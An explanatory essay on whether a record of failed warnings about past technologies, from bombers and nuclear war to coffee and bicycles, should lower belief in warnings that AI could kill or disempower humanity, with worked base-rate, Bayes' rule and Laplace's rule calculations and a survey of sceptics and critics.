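# Failed warnings about past technologies as evidence against AI warnings

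## The argument and the terms it uses

The argument from failed warnings is that people have predicted ruin from many new technologies, most of that ruin never came, and present warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) therefore deserve less belief than they would without that record. The warnings at issue are the gravest ones, that AI systems more capable than people will escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. They drew fresh attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade above 10 per cent.

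Ronald Bailey made the argument briefly in 2023 in Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, a response to an open letter that had asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He cited four old forecasts, only the first of which concerned a new invention. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, thinking of nuclear war, said in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against human survival. The biologist Paul Ehrlich said in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution expected 75 per cent of animal species to be extinct before 2000, and the geologist Colin Campbell predicted in 2002 that oil production would peak around 2022, with war and possibly human extinction to follow. Because these predictions failed, Bailey advised readers to be skeptical of fears about AI.

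People who argue this way seldom write out the steps. In full they are roughly these:

1. Warnings of catastrophe from AI belong to a larger set: warnings that some new technology was unprecedented, beyond control and ruinous.
2. In most past cases in that set, the ruin did not come.
3. When a new case belongs to a set with a known record, that record should fix the starting probability for the new case, unless the new case differs from the old ones in a way that bears on the outcome.
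4. Nobody has shown that the AI warnings differ in such a way. Calling AI unlike anything before it does not show it, because earlier warners said the same of their own technologies.
5. Therefore warnings about AI deserve a low starting probability, and anyone who wants a higher one owes specific evidence about AI.

The conclusion is about where people should start, and evidence can still change their minds. Some writers claim more. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis takes it as settled that the warnings are wrong and asks only why anyone makes them. Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, they don't show that the warnings are wrong. The argument seems to appear mainly in columns and blog posts, which may be why its stronger and weaker forms aren't clearly separated. The philosophical paper *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs three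 common sceptical arguments, but not this one.

### Base rates, priors and Bayes' rule

Premises 2 and 3 depend on a few ideas from probability theory. A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. Suppose a fox has come into a farmer's yard on one night in ten. The reference class is past nights, and the base rate is 10 per cent. A farmer who knows nothing else about tonight should put the chance of a fox at 10 per cent too. That figure is the prior, the probability a person gives to a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it.

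Now the farmer's dog barks. It barks on 90 per cent of nights with a fox and, because of cats or the wind, on 30 per cent of nights without one. A bark is therefore three times as probable with a fox as without one. This is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Bayes' rule tells the farmer how far to change the prior. It is simplest in odds, which set the chance that something is so against the chance that it is not, so that 10 per cent becomes 1 to 9. Teaching pages such as the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* set it out in this form:

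posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

"Posterior" means "after the evidence". Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by three gives posterior odds of 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25 per cent.

Over a hundred nights the dog barks on 36, and on 27 of those no fox comes. Three barks in four are false, but a bark still raises the chance of a fox from 10 per cent to 25. So a long list of false barks does not make the dog useless. To judge the dog, the farmer has to know how often it barks when a fox comes and how often it barks when none does. If it barked every night, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and a bark would leave the farmer's estimate at 10 per cent. A bark could push the estimate below that base rate only if the dog barked less often when a fox was about.

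A record of failed warnings can show, at most, that the people who give warnings have no skill at predicting harm. Their warnings would then provide no evidence either way, and the prior probability of harm would stay the same. A low prior would need some other justification.

The prior can also change with the class of events used to estimate it. Foxes may come on one night in ten over the year but on one in three in winter, and tonight may be a winter night. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek explains that the same event falls under many descriptions, and its probability can change with the description. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as frequency in a class. Hájek argues that rival accounts have their own versions of the problem, including the account that treats probability as a person's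 degree of belief. AI can be classed as a new technology, a large social change or a possible cause of extinction, and these classes may not have similar base rates.

### Outcomes, testimony and origins

Three different arguments share the same name, and one article can contain all of them. City AM's *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been* argues that mass adoption of technology has always turned out well for humanity, that the recurring fear of mass unemployment or other widespread hardship has never proved correct, and that humans evolved to attend more to risks than to rewards. The first claim is about technologies, the second is about the people who warn, and the third is about where fear comes from, and each could be true even if the others were false.

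The argument from outcomes holds that technologies have rarely caused catastrophe. It doesn't depend on anyone having issued warnings, and it is the version that bears directly on the prior. Supporting it would require listing technologies without regard to how they turned out, fixing in advance how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and counting the cases that qualify. The count depends on that threshold. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, points to tobacco and lead in petrol, which harmed great numbers of people after too little worry. They would appear in a count of mass harms but not in a count of extinctions. Even a list of a hundred technologies with no catastrophes would not be enough to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from a risk of zero, because if one technology in a hundred were catastrophic, a list of that length would still contain no catastrophes about 37 per cent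 of the time. For human extinction, the record would contain no cases whatever the risk had been, because anyone able to examine it must belong to a species that survived.

The argument from testimony is that people who warn about technology are unreliable because they are often wrong. Jason Feifer (2018) makes this argument, calling the record of technological fear-mongering weak, though he allows that today's fears may turn out to be justified. For the podcast "Pessimists Archive", he and a collaborator had spent years reading old alarms about dozens of innovations that people now take for granted. Such material covers only false alarms, and the argument also needs the warnings that came true and the dangers nobody warned about. Alexander similarly says that anyone who invokes the habit of needless panic should first establish that it is more common than the habit of ignoring real trouble,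 a task he places somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

The argument also needs a rule for what counts as a wrong warning. Strictly, a false alarm is a warning of a danger that did not exist, which excludes warnings of dangers that people averted or that are still pending. Warnings that gave a danger a low probability are even harder to judge. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, jokes that if humanity is still here in ten years, those who now speak of a 10 per cent chance of extinction will claim to have been 90 per cent right. His complaint is fair about any single forecast, because only a batch of such forecasts can show whether 10 per cent was a good estimate.

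Another argument, the argument from origins, is that such fears arise whether or not there is danger. Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), writes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply." ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023) describes a report that treats fear of generative AI as part of a predictable cycle going back to the printing press. Supporting this argument would require comparing dangerous technologies with safe ones and finding about as much fear of each. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* mentions roughly this kind of evidence, reporting that George Gaskell of the London School of Economics wrote in 1999 that the volume of media coverage predicted public fear and the underlying risk did not.

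That result, reported here at second hand, concerns the public. It does not show whether specialists' warnings track actual danger, and the same column concedes that alarms from AI's own builders are new. Alexander adds that for any proposed bias towards worry, one can propose an opposite bias towards ignoring danger, and someone then has to find out which is stronger. Even if the origins argument succeeded completely, it would only lower the likelihood ratio to 1. Landau-Taylor accepts something close to this when he says that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which should be evaluated separately from the broader trend.

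### Unprecedented, uncontrollable, catastrophic

Premise 1 combines three claims in one warning. "Unprecedented" means that a technology differs in kind from all earlier ones, so past experience is no guide to it. "Uncontrollable" means that nobody will be able to stop it or steer its use. "Catastrophic", in this dispute, means harmful on the scale of the end of civilisation or of humanity. Someone who warned about a past technology may have been right on one of these claims and wrong on another.

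Judging whether a warning came true requires knowing its mechanism, the causal path by which the harm was supposed to come about. In a parliamentary debate on disarmament in 1932, Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said that abolishing flight was impossible, because mankind had never gone back on a new invention, and that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, with air power as the chief cause. He was largely right about control, since governments kept their bombers and used them on London, Dresden and Tokyo. But he was wrong about the catastrophe. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed around seven per cent of Europe's people, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the 17th century. Mueller quotes the same sentence of Baldwin's but compares it with the record of chemical weapons, which, as he says, were new in the First World War. Armies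 almost never used gas in the next war, so a warning that it was uncontrollable would have failed, but Baldwin was talking about aircraft.

Lewis, who calls AI the latest in a series of panics, grants that nuclear weapons are the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. So at least one technology was rightly called unprecedented, though the catastrophe has not happened. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau went further and declared that nothing could be done to prevent a strategic nuclear war. Mueller treats the peaceful end of the Cold War as refuting him. It does refute his claim that war could not be prevented, at least for that period, but the weapons still exist, and a catastrophe remains possible as long as they do.

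Some old anxieties about technology included no prediction of ruin. The Economist's *Pessimism v progress* quotes a 1979 New York Times article on growing doubts about society's ability to rein in "the seemingly runaway forces of technology". Those doubts are about control, so counting them among the failed prophecies of doom overstates the number of failed predictions.

Of the three claims, the one about precedent is special because it affects whether the argument applies to AI at all. If AI differs in kind from everything before it, premise 4 fails and every comparison with the past weakens. That includes the comparisons warners draw with past disasters, so neither side can get a probability from the claim. But if people say the same about every technology, their saying it about AI is weak evidence that it is true. Coxon's version was that "no other human activity poses this level of danger".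 *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* finds a similar conviction of looming extinction in the 1920s, and adds that the similarity doesn't make today's fears baseless.

The economist Robin Hanson replies in *this time is always different*, on Overcoming Bias, that most of the huge changes of the last few centuries were unprecedented on some measure. Being new in some respect therefore doesn't set AI apart from them. Hanson wants concrete reasons to expect this change to be unusually bad.

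That demand seems right, and it suggests that a useful claim that AI is unprecedented would name a difference in whatever kept earlier harms within bounds. City AM's column unintentionally offers a candidate. It attributes the good record partly to slowness, since big technological changes take longer than people expect and society has time to bring them under control. If that is why the record is good, it applies to AI only to the extent that the changes AI brings are also slow.

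Both sides can accept Bayes' rule and agree that many old prophecies failed. They disagree about whether Russell's warnings about nuclear weapons or Baldwin's about bombers concerned the same kind of danger as Hubinger's, and so whether premise 1 compares like with like. They also disagree about how often past warnings were wrong, once averted and pending dangers are no longer counted as false alarms, and about whether the people who compiled the lists of past warnings were looking for failures. They dispute how far one person's false alarm should lower trust in another person, and how much a thousand signatures strengthen a warning when the signatories share an assumption or a source. Each side also interprets the shorter record of warnings about AI itself in its own favour.

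## The case for discounting AI warnings

One argument for discounting AI warnings starts with how past technologies turned out, before considering the people who give the warnings. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, makes this argument in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*. It counts about six general-purpose technologies in modern times, meaning inventions that many industries use and that wider social changes build on. Its examples are electricity, fossil fuel energy, motorised machinery and transport, telecommunications and digital computing. All of them brought trouble, including pollution and climate change, but ITIF judges the balance overwhelmingly positive.

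ITIF acknowledges that the good record of past technologies is "much less reassuring" if AI really is like no technology before it, so it spends most of the article arguing that AI has a long history. Alan Turing was writing about algorithms in the 1930s, the mathematics of neural networks goes back to the 1940s, and researchers demonstrated machine learning in the 1950s. On this account, the recent change is in the supply of data, processing power and cheap cloud computing. That seems a fair history of the ideas, but it doesn't settle how much harm AI can do, since the atomic bomb also came out of decades of published physics. ITIF's more relevant point is that people still have to oversee AI in medicine, law, defence and research, though this describes present systems and could change.

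Dossier's newsletter article *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* presents the same inference as a bet. It takes nine cases from Techlashed, an online timeline of technology panics by Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University: writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games, and the internet with social media. The article accepts that AI could be different, but says that for anyone placing bets "the historical ledger is lopsided to the point of being nearly one-sided". This is premise 3 of the argument in everyday words. Most of the fears were modest. Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, worried that writing would weaken memory, and people in the 1890s worried that cycling would disfigure the face.

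A City AM columnist, writing in about 2018, describes an exchange with an MIT professor who believed AI would destroy jobs. The professor objected that nobody could prove new technology would always turn out well. The columnist replied that perhaps nobody could, but so far it always had. He also gives a reason to expect this to continue: people who see a menace focus on one harm and fail to imagine how societies and markets will adapt. His example is the fear that self-driving vehicles would suddenly put drivers out of work. Cars and lorries stay on the road for 15 years or more, and manufacturers would need years to build replacements. This explanation strengthens the case, because past success is a better guide to the future when there is a reason for it than when it could be luck.

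### The record of the people who warned

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington bases his argument on past warnings of disaster. His CSIS essay begins with a 1964 *New Republic* announcement of an age of famine, and Lewis responds that the world got an age of obesity. Writers in the early 1970s thought the Earth could not sustain four billion people, and it now holds eight billion. A pundit said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, but Lewis puts the toll of Covid-19 at seven million over three years. He also lists peak oil, the energy crisis and the zombie apocalypse.

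Few of these are warnings about a new technology. Lewis has in effect widened the reference class to all predictions of catastrophe, which makes the list longer and the cases less alike. A defender could accept that and argue that if people generally predict catastrophe too readily, the subject of the prediction shouldn't matter much, and failed forecasts of famine would be evidence about the kind of judgement behind AI forecasts too.

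John Mueller's list is narrower and its names are more impressive. It begins with Baldwin's forecast of the end of European civilisation. After the Second World War, the novelist H.G. Wells declared that the end of everything people call life was close and unavoidable. Joseph Grew, an American ambassador whom Mueller calls normally sensible, thought war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world. The historian Arnold Toynbee saw Western wars growing steadily in intensity and concluded that the Second World War was not the climax. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau forecast an unpreventable nuclear war. In 1982 Jonathan Schell told readers of his best-seller *The Fate of the Earth* that they would soon have to choose between extinction and ridding the world of nuclear weapons.

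Neither of Schell's alternatives happened. As Mueller points out, the rival powers settled nearly all their major disputes with hardly a shot fired.

His list works best as an argument against deferring to experts. Toynbee and Morgenthau had spent their careers studying what they feared, and nothing suggests that their fear was insincere. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has comparable standing. According to Prospect, he told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was "not unreasonable". If eminent people who knew their field were wrong about war so often, Hinton's eminence and sincerity should add less weight to the warning than a television audience might suppose.

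Mueller also says that the danger people fear keeps changing. In his account, after the Cold War they worried about the rise of Japan, later about China, and in this century about terrorism, and they turned to AI as those threats subsided. This is partly an argument about where alarm comes from, since it implies that some people will be alarmed about something whatever the facts. But he also approves of a *New York Times* editorial that said human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If an innovation needs restraining, the danger is real, so this part of his case supports confidence in governments more than distrust of those who warn them.

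*AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) describes the history of technology as full of apocalyptic warnings. George Pitcher, a priest and columnist, says his favourite is the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers unable to handle the year 2000 would crash aircraft and set off nuclear attacks. He worked on the problem in Britain's Cabinet Office, and he says none of this happened because "we were on top of it". By his own account, then, people averted at least part of the danger, so the Millennium Bug doesn't count as a false alarm.

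Another charge is what City AM's columnist calls the arrogance of the present. Each time, he says, the people involved believe they are the first in history to recognise the danger, and they dismiss earlier examples because "this time is different". His examples start in the 16th century, when Parliament banned mechanical gig mills, used in finishing cloth, and the hosiers' guild drove William Lee out of Britain for inventing a better knitting frame. The Luddites followed in the 19th century, and in the 1990s people feared for jobs at stock exchanges as trading went electronic.

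Grady and Castro (2023) give a recent example in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. Tristan Harris, a former technologist who campaigns against the harms of social media, said in the film *The Social Dilemma* that nobody had been upset when bicycles appeared. In fact, newspapers of the time had accused bicycles of driving people insane and causing bodily ailments. Harris had used the supposed calm as evidence that social media was different, so his mistake about the history undermines that evidence. This objection is weaker against someone who knows about the old alarms and can say what has changed.

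The science writer Philip Ball (2026) maintains in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators. Like Lewis's argument about prophets of famine, this is an argument about testimony, but its reference class is AI insiders. In Prospect, Ball recalls that some of the field's founders, in the 1950s, expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades. A computer first beat the world chess champion in 1997, and IBM had built that machine only to play chess. Such errors are a reason to doubt insiders' predictions about when powerful AI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to doubt their predictions about what would happen once it did.

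### Where the fear comes from

Lewis traces the fear of AI mainly to nuclear war. He says in the CSIS essay that a few decades ago, a war with thousands of warheads would have killed hundreds of millions of people, and missiles could reach their targets in less than 40 minutes. Films such as *On the Beach*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla* turned that threat into a familiar story in which uncontrolled science endangers everyone. Audiences then applied the story to technologies that were less powerful than the bomb.

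Lewis adds that, more recently, the 9/11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and defeats in Middle Eastern wars weakened Americans' belief that their society can manage change, and that the internet rewards whoever tells the most frightening story. These causes might explain why a mistaken belief spread, but they can't show that the belief is mistaken, and he doesn't use them for that.

Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 history in Palladium is the most careful version of the argument from origins, partly because he asks when the fear began. The nearest thing he finds before modern times is Christian millenarianism, but those believers expected Christ, not a machine, to end the old order and bring a permanent utopia. The early Industrial Revolution produced nothing similar. Benjamin Franklin saw the first balloons, understood that air power would change war, and hoped it might convince rulers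 of the folly of fighting. In the later 19th century some intellectuals worried that Britain's coal would run out and that industrial civilisation would end as a result, but the public took little notice.

On his account, popular fear of ruin by technology began just after the First World War. At first, few people named the weapon they expected to cause it. T.A. Rickard, a writer on mining, warned in 1932 of a civilisation destroyed by forces it had created and could not curb, though Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) had poison gas annihilate the population of Europe. After 1945, people more often expected a specific technology to end civilisation within their lifetimes. They first feared the blast of nuclear bombs, then worldwide fallout from the "cobalt bombs" that the physicist Leo Szilard described in 1950, and then, in the 1980s, nuclear winter. Fears about overpopulation,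 exhausted resources, pollution and global warming followed a similar course.

Palladium also sets out how such a fear spreads:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went to its furthest extreme. The reasoning is usually sound, given its assumptions.
2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of how this could happen within a decade or two. The arguments are looser at this stage, though careful authors mark their assumptions.
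3. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the picture and drop the qualifications.
4. After 20 or 30 years without a catastrophe, people drift away. Usually nobody has refuted the original argument.

According to Landau-Taylor, the weak point in AI warnings is the step from "possible in principle" to "soon". He grants that machines more intelligent than people could be dangerous, and calls the idea obvious and old, but he disputes the evidence about timing. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive assumed a path of development that she described as relatively unrealistic and chose because it was simpler to analyse. The scenario *AI 2027* had to add a note explaining that 2027 was its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. A reader who meets such work only secondhand will probably hear more certainty than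 the original expressed, and has some reason to discount for that.

His dates are hard to reconcile with another explanation from those who discount AI warnings. If people fear new technology because they evolved to notice risks, as City AM's columnist thinks, apocalyptic fears should have appeared with steam engines and railways. Instinct might explain "bicycle face", but it does not explain why popular visions of civilisation's end only began in 1918.

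Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, traces scientific ideas of catastrophe much further back. The Stoic philosopher Seneca, writing on comets, assumed that the heavens were unstable and that worlds ended repeatedly. After Newton published the *Principia*, astronomers seriously worried about whether the solar system was stable. These were fears about nature, so they don't contradict Landau-Taylor's date for fears about technology. But Schliesser also remarks that apocalyptic feelings were to be expected once science could produce weapons of mass destruction at limited cost. On that view, people began to fear ruin by technology at about the time technology became capable of something like it, so the fear was partly a response to real danger, which the argument from origins denies.

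Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, offer a more mechanical account, which they call the "tech panic cycle". In the first stage, Trusting Beginnings, few people know about the new tool and only a few critics object. In Rising Panic, politicians, threatened industries and journalists repeat the criticism until only the most extreme claims get attention. In Deflating Fears, the public uses the tool and finds it useful. In the last stage, Moving On, the critics turn to something newer. Grady and Castro attribute the cycle to elites who dislike cheap access to culture, established industries, professional critics who need funding or readers, and the news media.

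People who discount AI warnings cite the histories of printed books, recorded sound and film. Newspapers in the late 19th century blamed novels for suicides and murders. The composer John Philip Sousa warned in 1906 that recordings would ruin singing, and in 1942 the American musicians' union stopped its members from recording. As British Home Secretary in 1916, Herbert Samuel attributed much of the rise in juvenile delinquency to films. In 1932, when he was Home Secretary again, he told Parliament that on the whole the cinema prevented more crime than it caused.

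In May 2023 Grady and Castro placed generative AI in Rising Panic, the second stage of their cycle, and advised governments to hold off on laws aimed directly at it until the last stage. They concede that unrealized fears do not prove there was no risk, since societies and markets often adapted to reduce it. The cycle is also hard to use for forecasting, because a justified alarm would begin the same way, with a few critics, and spread through politicians and the press. Only the later stages distinguish it from a panic, so anyone who puts AI in the second stage is already assuming that the third and fourth will come. Their cases are also all media for culture and entertainment, which no one expected to kill large numbers of people.

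Ball's account in Prospect is more specific to AI. People told stories about dangerous artificial beings long before computers existed, including Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* in 1818, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* in 1872, with its machines, and Karel Čapek's 1920 play *RUR*, in which factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity. *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator* brought the plot to film. Ball thinks AI companies have exploited these stories by presenting their founders as men of special genius, whose products must be dangerous because they are so clever. An interviewer who hears that AI may kill everyone can then easily picture it, but is poorly equipped to question the person making the claim.

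He would probably not welcome a calculation here, because he says the real counter-argument is about framing, not probabilities. He wants people to focus on harms already under way, such as job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. That is an argument about priorities, and it could be right even if the chance of extinction were 10 per cent. His history of stories describes how fiction prepared people to fear intelligent machines. Like other arguments from origins, it gives little reason to think the chance is lower, because fiction would have had this effect whether the machines turned out safe or dangerous.

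### The arithmetic behind the discount

None of these writers says how large the discount should be. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, supplied a standard way to calculate one. His rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will be a hit from the number of hits so far:

probability of a hit next time = (hits + 1) / (cases + 2)

If a fair-minded historian collected 20 past warnings of technological catastrophe and found that none came true, Laplace's rule of succession would give the next warning a 1 in 22 chance of coming true, or about 4.5 per cent.

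The extra 1 and 2 come from the starting assumption. Let *p* be the unknown share of such warnings that come true, and treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before looking at any cases. Each value of *p* would produce 20 failures in a row with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰, so after the 20 failures each value keeps a weight in that proportion. Low values keep nearly all their weight, and high values lose nearly all of it. The weighted average of *p* is

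∫ *p*(1 − *p*)²⁰ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)²⁰ d*p* = 1/462 ÷ 1/21 = 1/22

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

The result depends on the rule's assumptions. Under the rule, the first warning has a 50 per cent chance of coming true, which a sceptic could reasonably call far too high. Someone who started at 1 per cent, and held that view as firmly as if they had seen 1 warning in 100 come true, would be at 1 in 120 after the 20 failures, or about 0.8 per cent. Using the rule also means assuming that every warning has the same chance of coming true, that outcomes are independent given that chance, and that the historian has classified each outcome correctly. If one of the 20 warnings had in fact come true, the estimate would double to about 9 per cent. Landau-Taylor casts doubt on the assumption of a constant chance when he accepts in Palladium that technology's power to destroy grows over time and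 that civilisation is surely closer to such a disaster than it was in 1918.

The estimate also depends on the length of the list. Dossier's nine panics would give 1 in 11, about 9 per cent. Six general-purpose technologies without a catastrophe, roughly ITIF's count, would give 1 in 8. Bringing the estimate down to 1 in 1,000 by this rule would take 998 failed warnings and none that came true. The technologies most like AI in their reach are too few to give strong reassurance, and a list long enough to do so has to include technologies much less like AI, such as bicycles and cameras.

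Laplace's rule treats warnings as a class and counts how many came true. Bayes' rule can separate the danger of technologies from the reliability of the people who warn about them. Suppose that 2 per cent of major technologies are catastrophically dangerous, and that warnings appear for 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 60 per cent of the safe ones. These figures are invented to fit the sceptics' picture of a society that raises the alarm about most things. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Prior odds of 2 to 98 become 3 to 98, so a warning raises the probability that a technology is catastrophically dangerous from 2 per cent to about 3.

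If 20 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, and warnings are made about 18 of those and 588 of the 980 safe ones, then 588 of the 606 warnings are false, or 97 per cent. A historian in such a world would find long lists of failures like those that Lewis and Mueller compile. The warnings would still carry a little information, because about 3 per cent of the technologies that attracted them would be dangerous, compared with about 0.5 per cent (2 of 394) of those that nobody warned about.

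In this calculation, the argument from outcomes, made in ITIF and Dossier, supports a low prior, here 2 per cent. The arguments from testimony and origins support raising the 60 per cent, because they imply that people warn about safe technologies almost as readily as about dangerous ones. If that figure rose to 90 per cent, a warning would leave the estimate at 2 per cent. The 4.5 per cent from Laplace's rule already describes technologies that people warned about, so multiplying its odds by 1.5 would count the warning twice.

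If the historical record is as these writers describe it, a starting probability of a few per cent is reasonable, and someone who starts at 50 per cent because experts sound worried has ignored useful evidence. The record counts against Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent but does not rule it out, because if one warning in ten came true, a run of 20 failures would still occur about 12 per cent of the time. A probability of 3 per cent does not by itself justify Grady and Castro's advice that governments wait. That decision also depends on what a law would cost and how much it would reduce the danger, and the calculation includes neither.

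The result is most sensitive to how often people warn about safe technologies, which depends on what counts as a warning. The figure of 60 per cent may be too low if any public worry counts, but it could be far too high if only warnings of mass death made by people who build the technology count. At 6 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be 15, and the same prior of 2 per cent would rise to about 23 per cent.

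## The case against discounting them

In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument*, Scott Alexander looks for an interpretation that makes sense of the argument that AI will be safe because a past worry proved unfounded. He was responding to an online thread he read in 2024, whose message he summarizes as people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and therefore AI will be safe too. He had heard the same argument many times from people he respects, usually with overpopulation or global cooling in place of coffee.

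His usual answer is that people have also worried about things that did happen, and nobody has explained why AI is more like coffee than like those. He illustrates the flaw in the argument's form with a parallel argument that AI is a kind of fish because he once heard of someone who wrongly believed that halibut weren't fish.

He tries two quick repairs to the argument. People may mean that most technologies don't go wrong, but they say the same about overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Or they may mean that prophets of doomsday have always failed, since the world is still here. But those prophets expected many people to die, not everyone, and mass death has happened, in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. Neither repair explains why people cite the failed warnings about coffee. But the point about technologies deserves more credit than he gives it. ITIF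 defends a version of it with some care, and other people's use of the same argument about overpopulation doesn't make it false.

### What one failed warning can prove

Perhaps the coffee story is just an existence proof, showing that people can be wrong to worry. Alexander answers that a single example refutes only someone who is completely certain, and hardly anyone in this dispute is. A person who expects to lose the lottery has no reason to become less sure after hearing that somebody won.

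The coffee story might instead work by reminding people of other panics, such as those about marijuana and violent video games, and of the rule of thumb that worries usually come to nothing. Alexander objects that people can just as easily remember dangers that society ignored. Besides tobacco and leaded petrol, he lists global warming, the painkiller OxyContin, al-Qaeda and the growing tension between European powers before the First World War. The rule of thumb helps only if needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and he admits that requiring proof of this would eliminate more than 90 per cent of discussion.

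He also considers whether the coffee story is one piece of evidence among many. Good tanks alone don't prove that Russia will win its war with Ukraine, but an article about them could reasonably shift readers' views a little. How much depends on how the writer found the fact. If two evenly matched armies differ in a hundred respects, each will be better in some of them. A writer who set out to find a Russian advantage was therefore sure to find one, and readers learn almost nothing from it. They learn slightly more from a writer who was looking at the war in general and happened to notice the tanks.

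A past false alarm is weaker evidence about how often warnings are wrong if someone went looking for it than if it was drawn at random. Suppose there were 100 past alarms about technology, and a reader thinks it equally likely that 95 or 50 of them were false. If an alarm drawn at random turns out to be false, that result had a probability of 0.95 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The likelihood ratio is 1.9, and the reader should now give the first case a probability of about 66 per cent. But if someone searches the 100 for a false alarm and reports finding one, the search would have succeeded in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 50 per cent.

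Reporting ten false alarms wouldn't help, since someone looking for them could find ten whether they were common or rare. Readers need to know how many alarms the searcher examined and how he chose them. Dossier's nine cases come from a timeline of panics, which is unlikely to include warnings that came true. Alexander's list of ignored dangers has the same defect, because he went looking for them too. His list shows that the sceptics' list is incomplete, but it can't show whether false alarms or ignored dangers are more common.

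### Rutherford and Szilard

Alexander then admits that he was once taken in by an argument of this kind. He had admired a story told by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who thinks that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that the physicist Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, had called hopes of getting power from atoms "the merest moonshine". The next day, 12 September 1933, Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction driven by neutrons. In March 1939 he demonstrated that neutrons could split uranium.

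Alexander says that, put unkindly, the lesson is that at least one thing experts called impossible was possible, so superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) is possible too. This argument has the same form as the coffee argument but supports the opposite side. He doesn't find a principle that would justify accepting one and rejecting the other, and he ends by asking readers to tell him if they catch him reasoning this way again.

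Russell's case seems to depend less on its historical example than the coffee thread does. The thread, as Alexander describes it, offers no argument beyond the example. Russell says outright that the Rutherford story proves nothing about AI, and uses it to challenge people who are confident that such a breakthrough is centuries away. His argument about mechanism doesn't depend on the story. He argues that people give a machine an objective that covers only some of the things they care about. A machine that pursues the objective very effectively will often push everything else to an extreme, because the objective places no limits on it.

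Russell's version also simplifies the story. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes *The Times*'s report of Rutherford's talk. Rutherford was discussing atoms struck by protons from a new accelerator, and he said that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way. As the post points out, that was perfectly reasonable. He was judging one method, and Szilard thought of a different one.

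The post also reports the view of the historian John Jenkin, who thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might release the energy and played down the prospect on purpose, to delay a terrible new weapon for as long as possible. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise describes Rutherford as afraid that the energy might escape before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. Jenkin's claim about motive is hard to confirm. If he is right, Rutherford reassured the public about a danger he took seriously, which would be a reason to treat experts' reassurances, as well as their warnings, with some care.

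Even the warning about coffee, which gave the coffeepocalypse argument its name, wasn't a false alarm. Kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people who organised in them contributed to the Glorious Revolution in England and later to the French Revolution.

### Trains, electricity, the collider and nuclear power

Sarah Guo, the founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, told a round table of technologists that people once saw everything from trains to electricity as the end of the world. Her remark prompted a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many of the regulars worry about AI, to look into what earlier generations had actually feared.

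The writer found no one who had described a way that railways could end the world. Victorians did fear "railway madness". Doctors speculated in medical journals that speed and jolting injured the brain, and that undetected sufferers might suddenly attack other passengers. Railway by-laws assigned "insane persons" to a separate carriage. These doctors were mistaken, but even the harm they described would have been limited to people inside the carriage.

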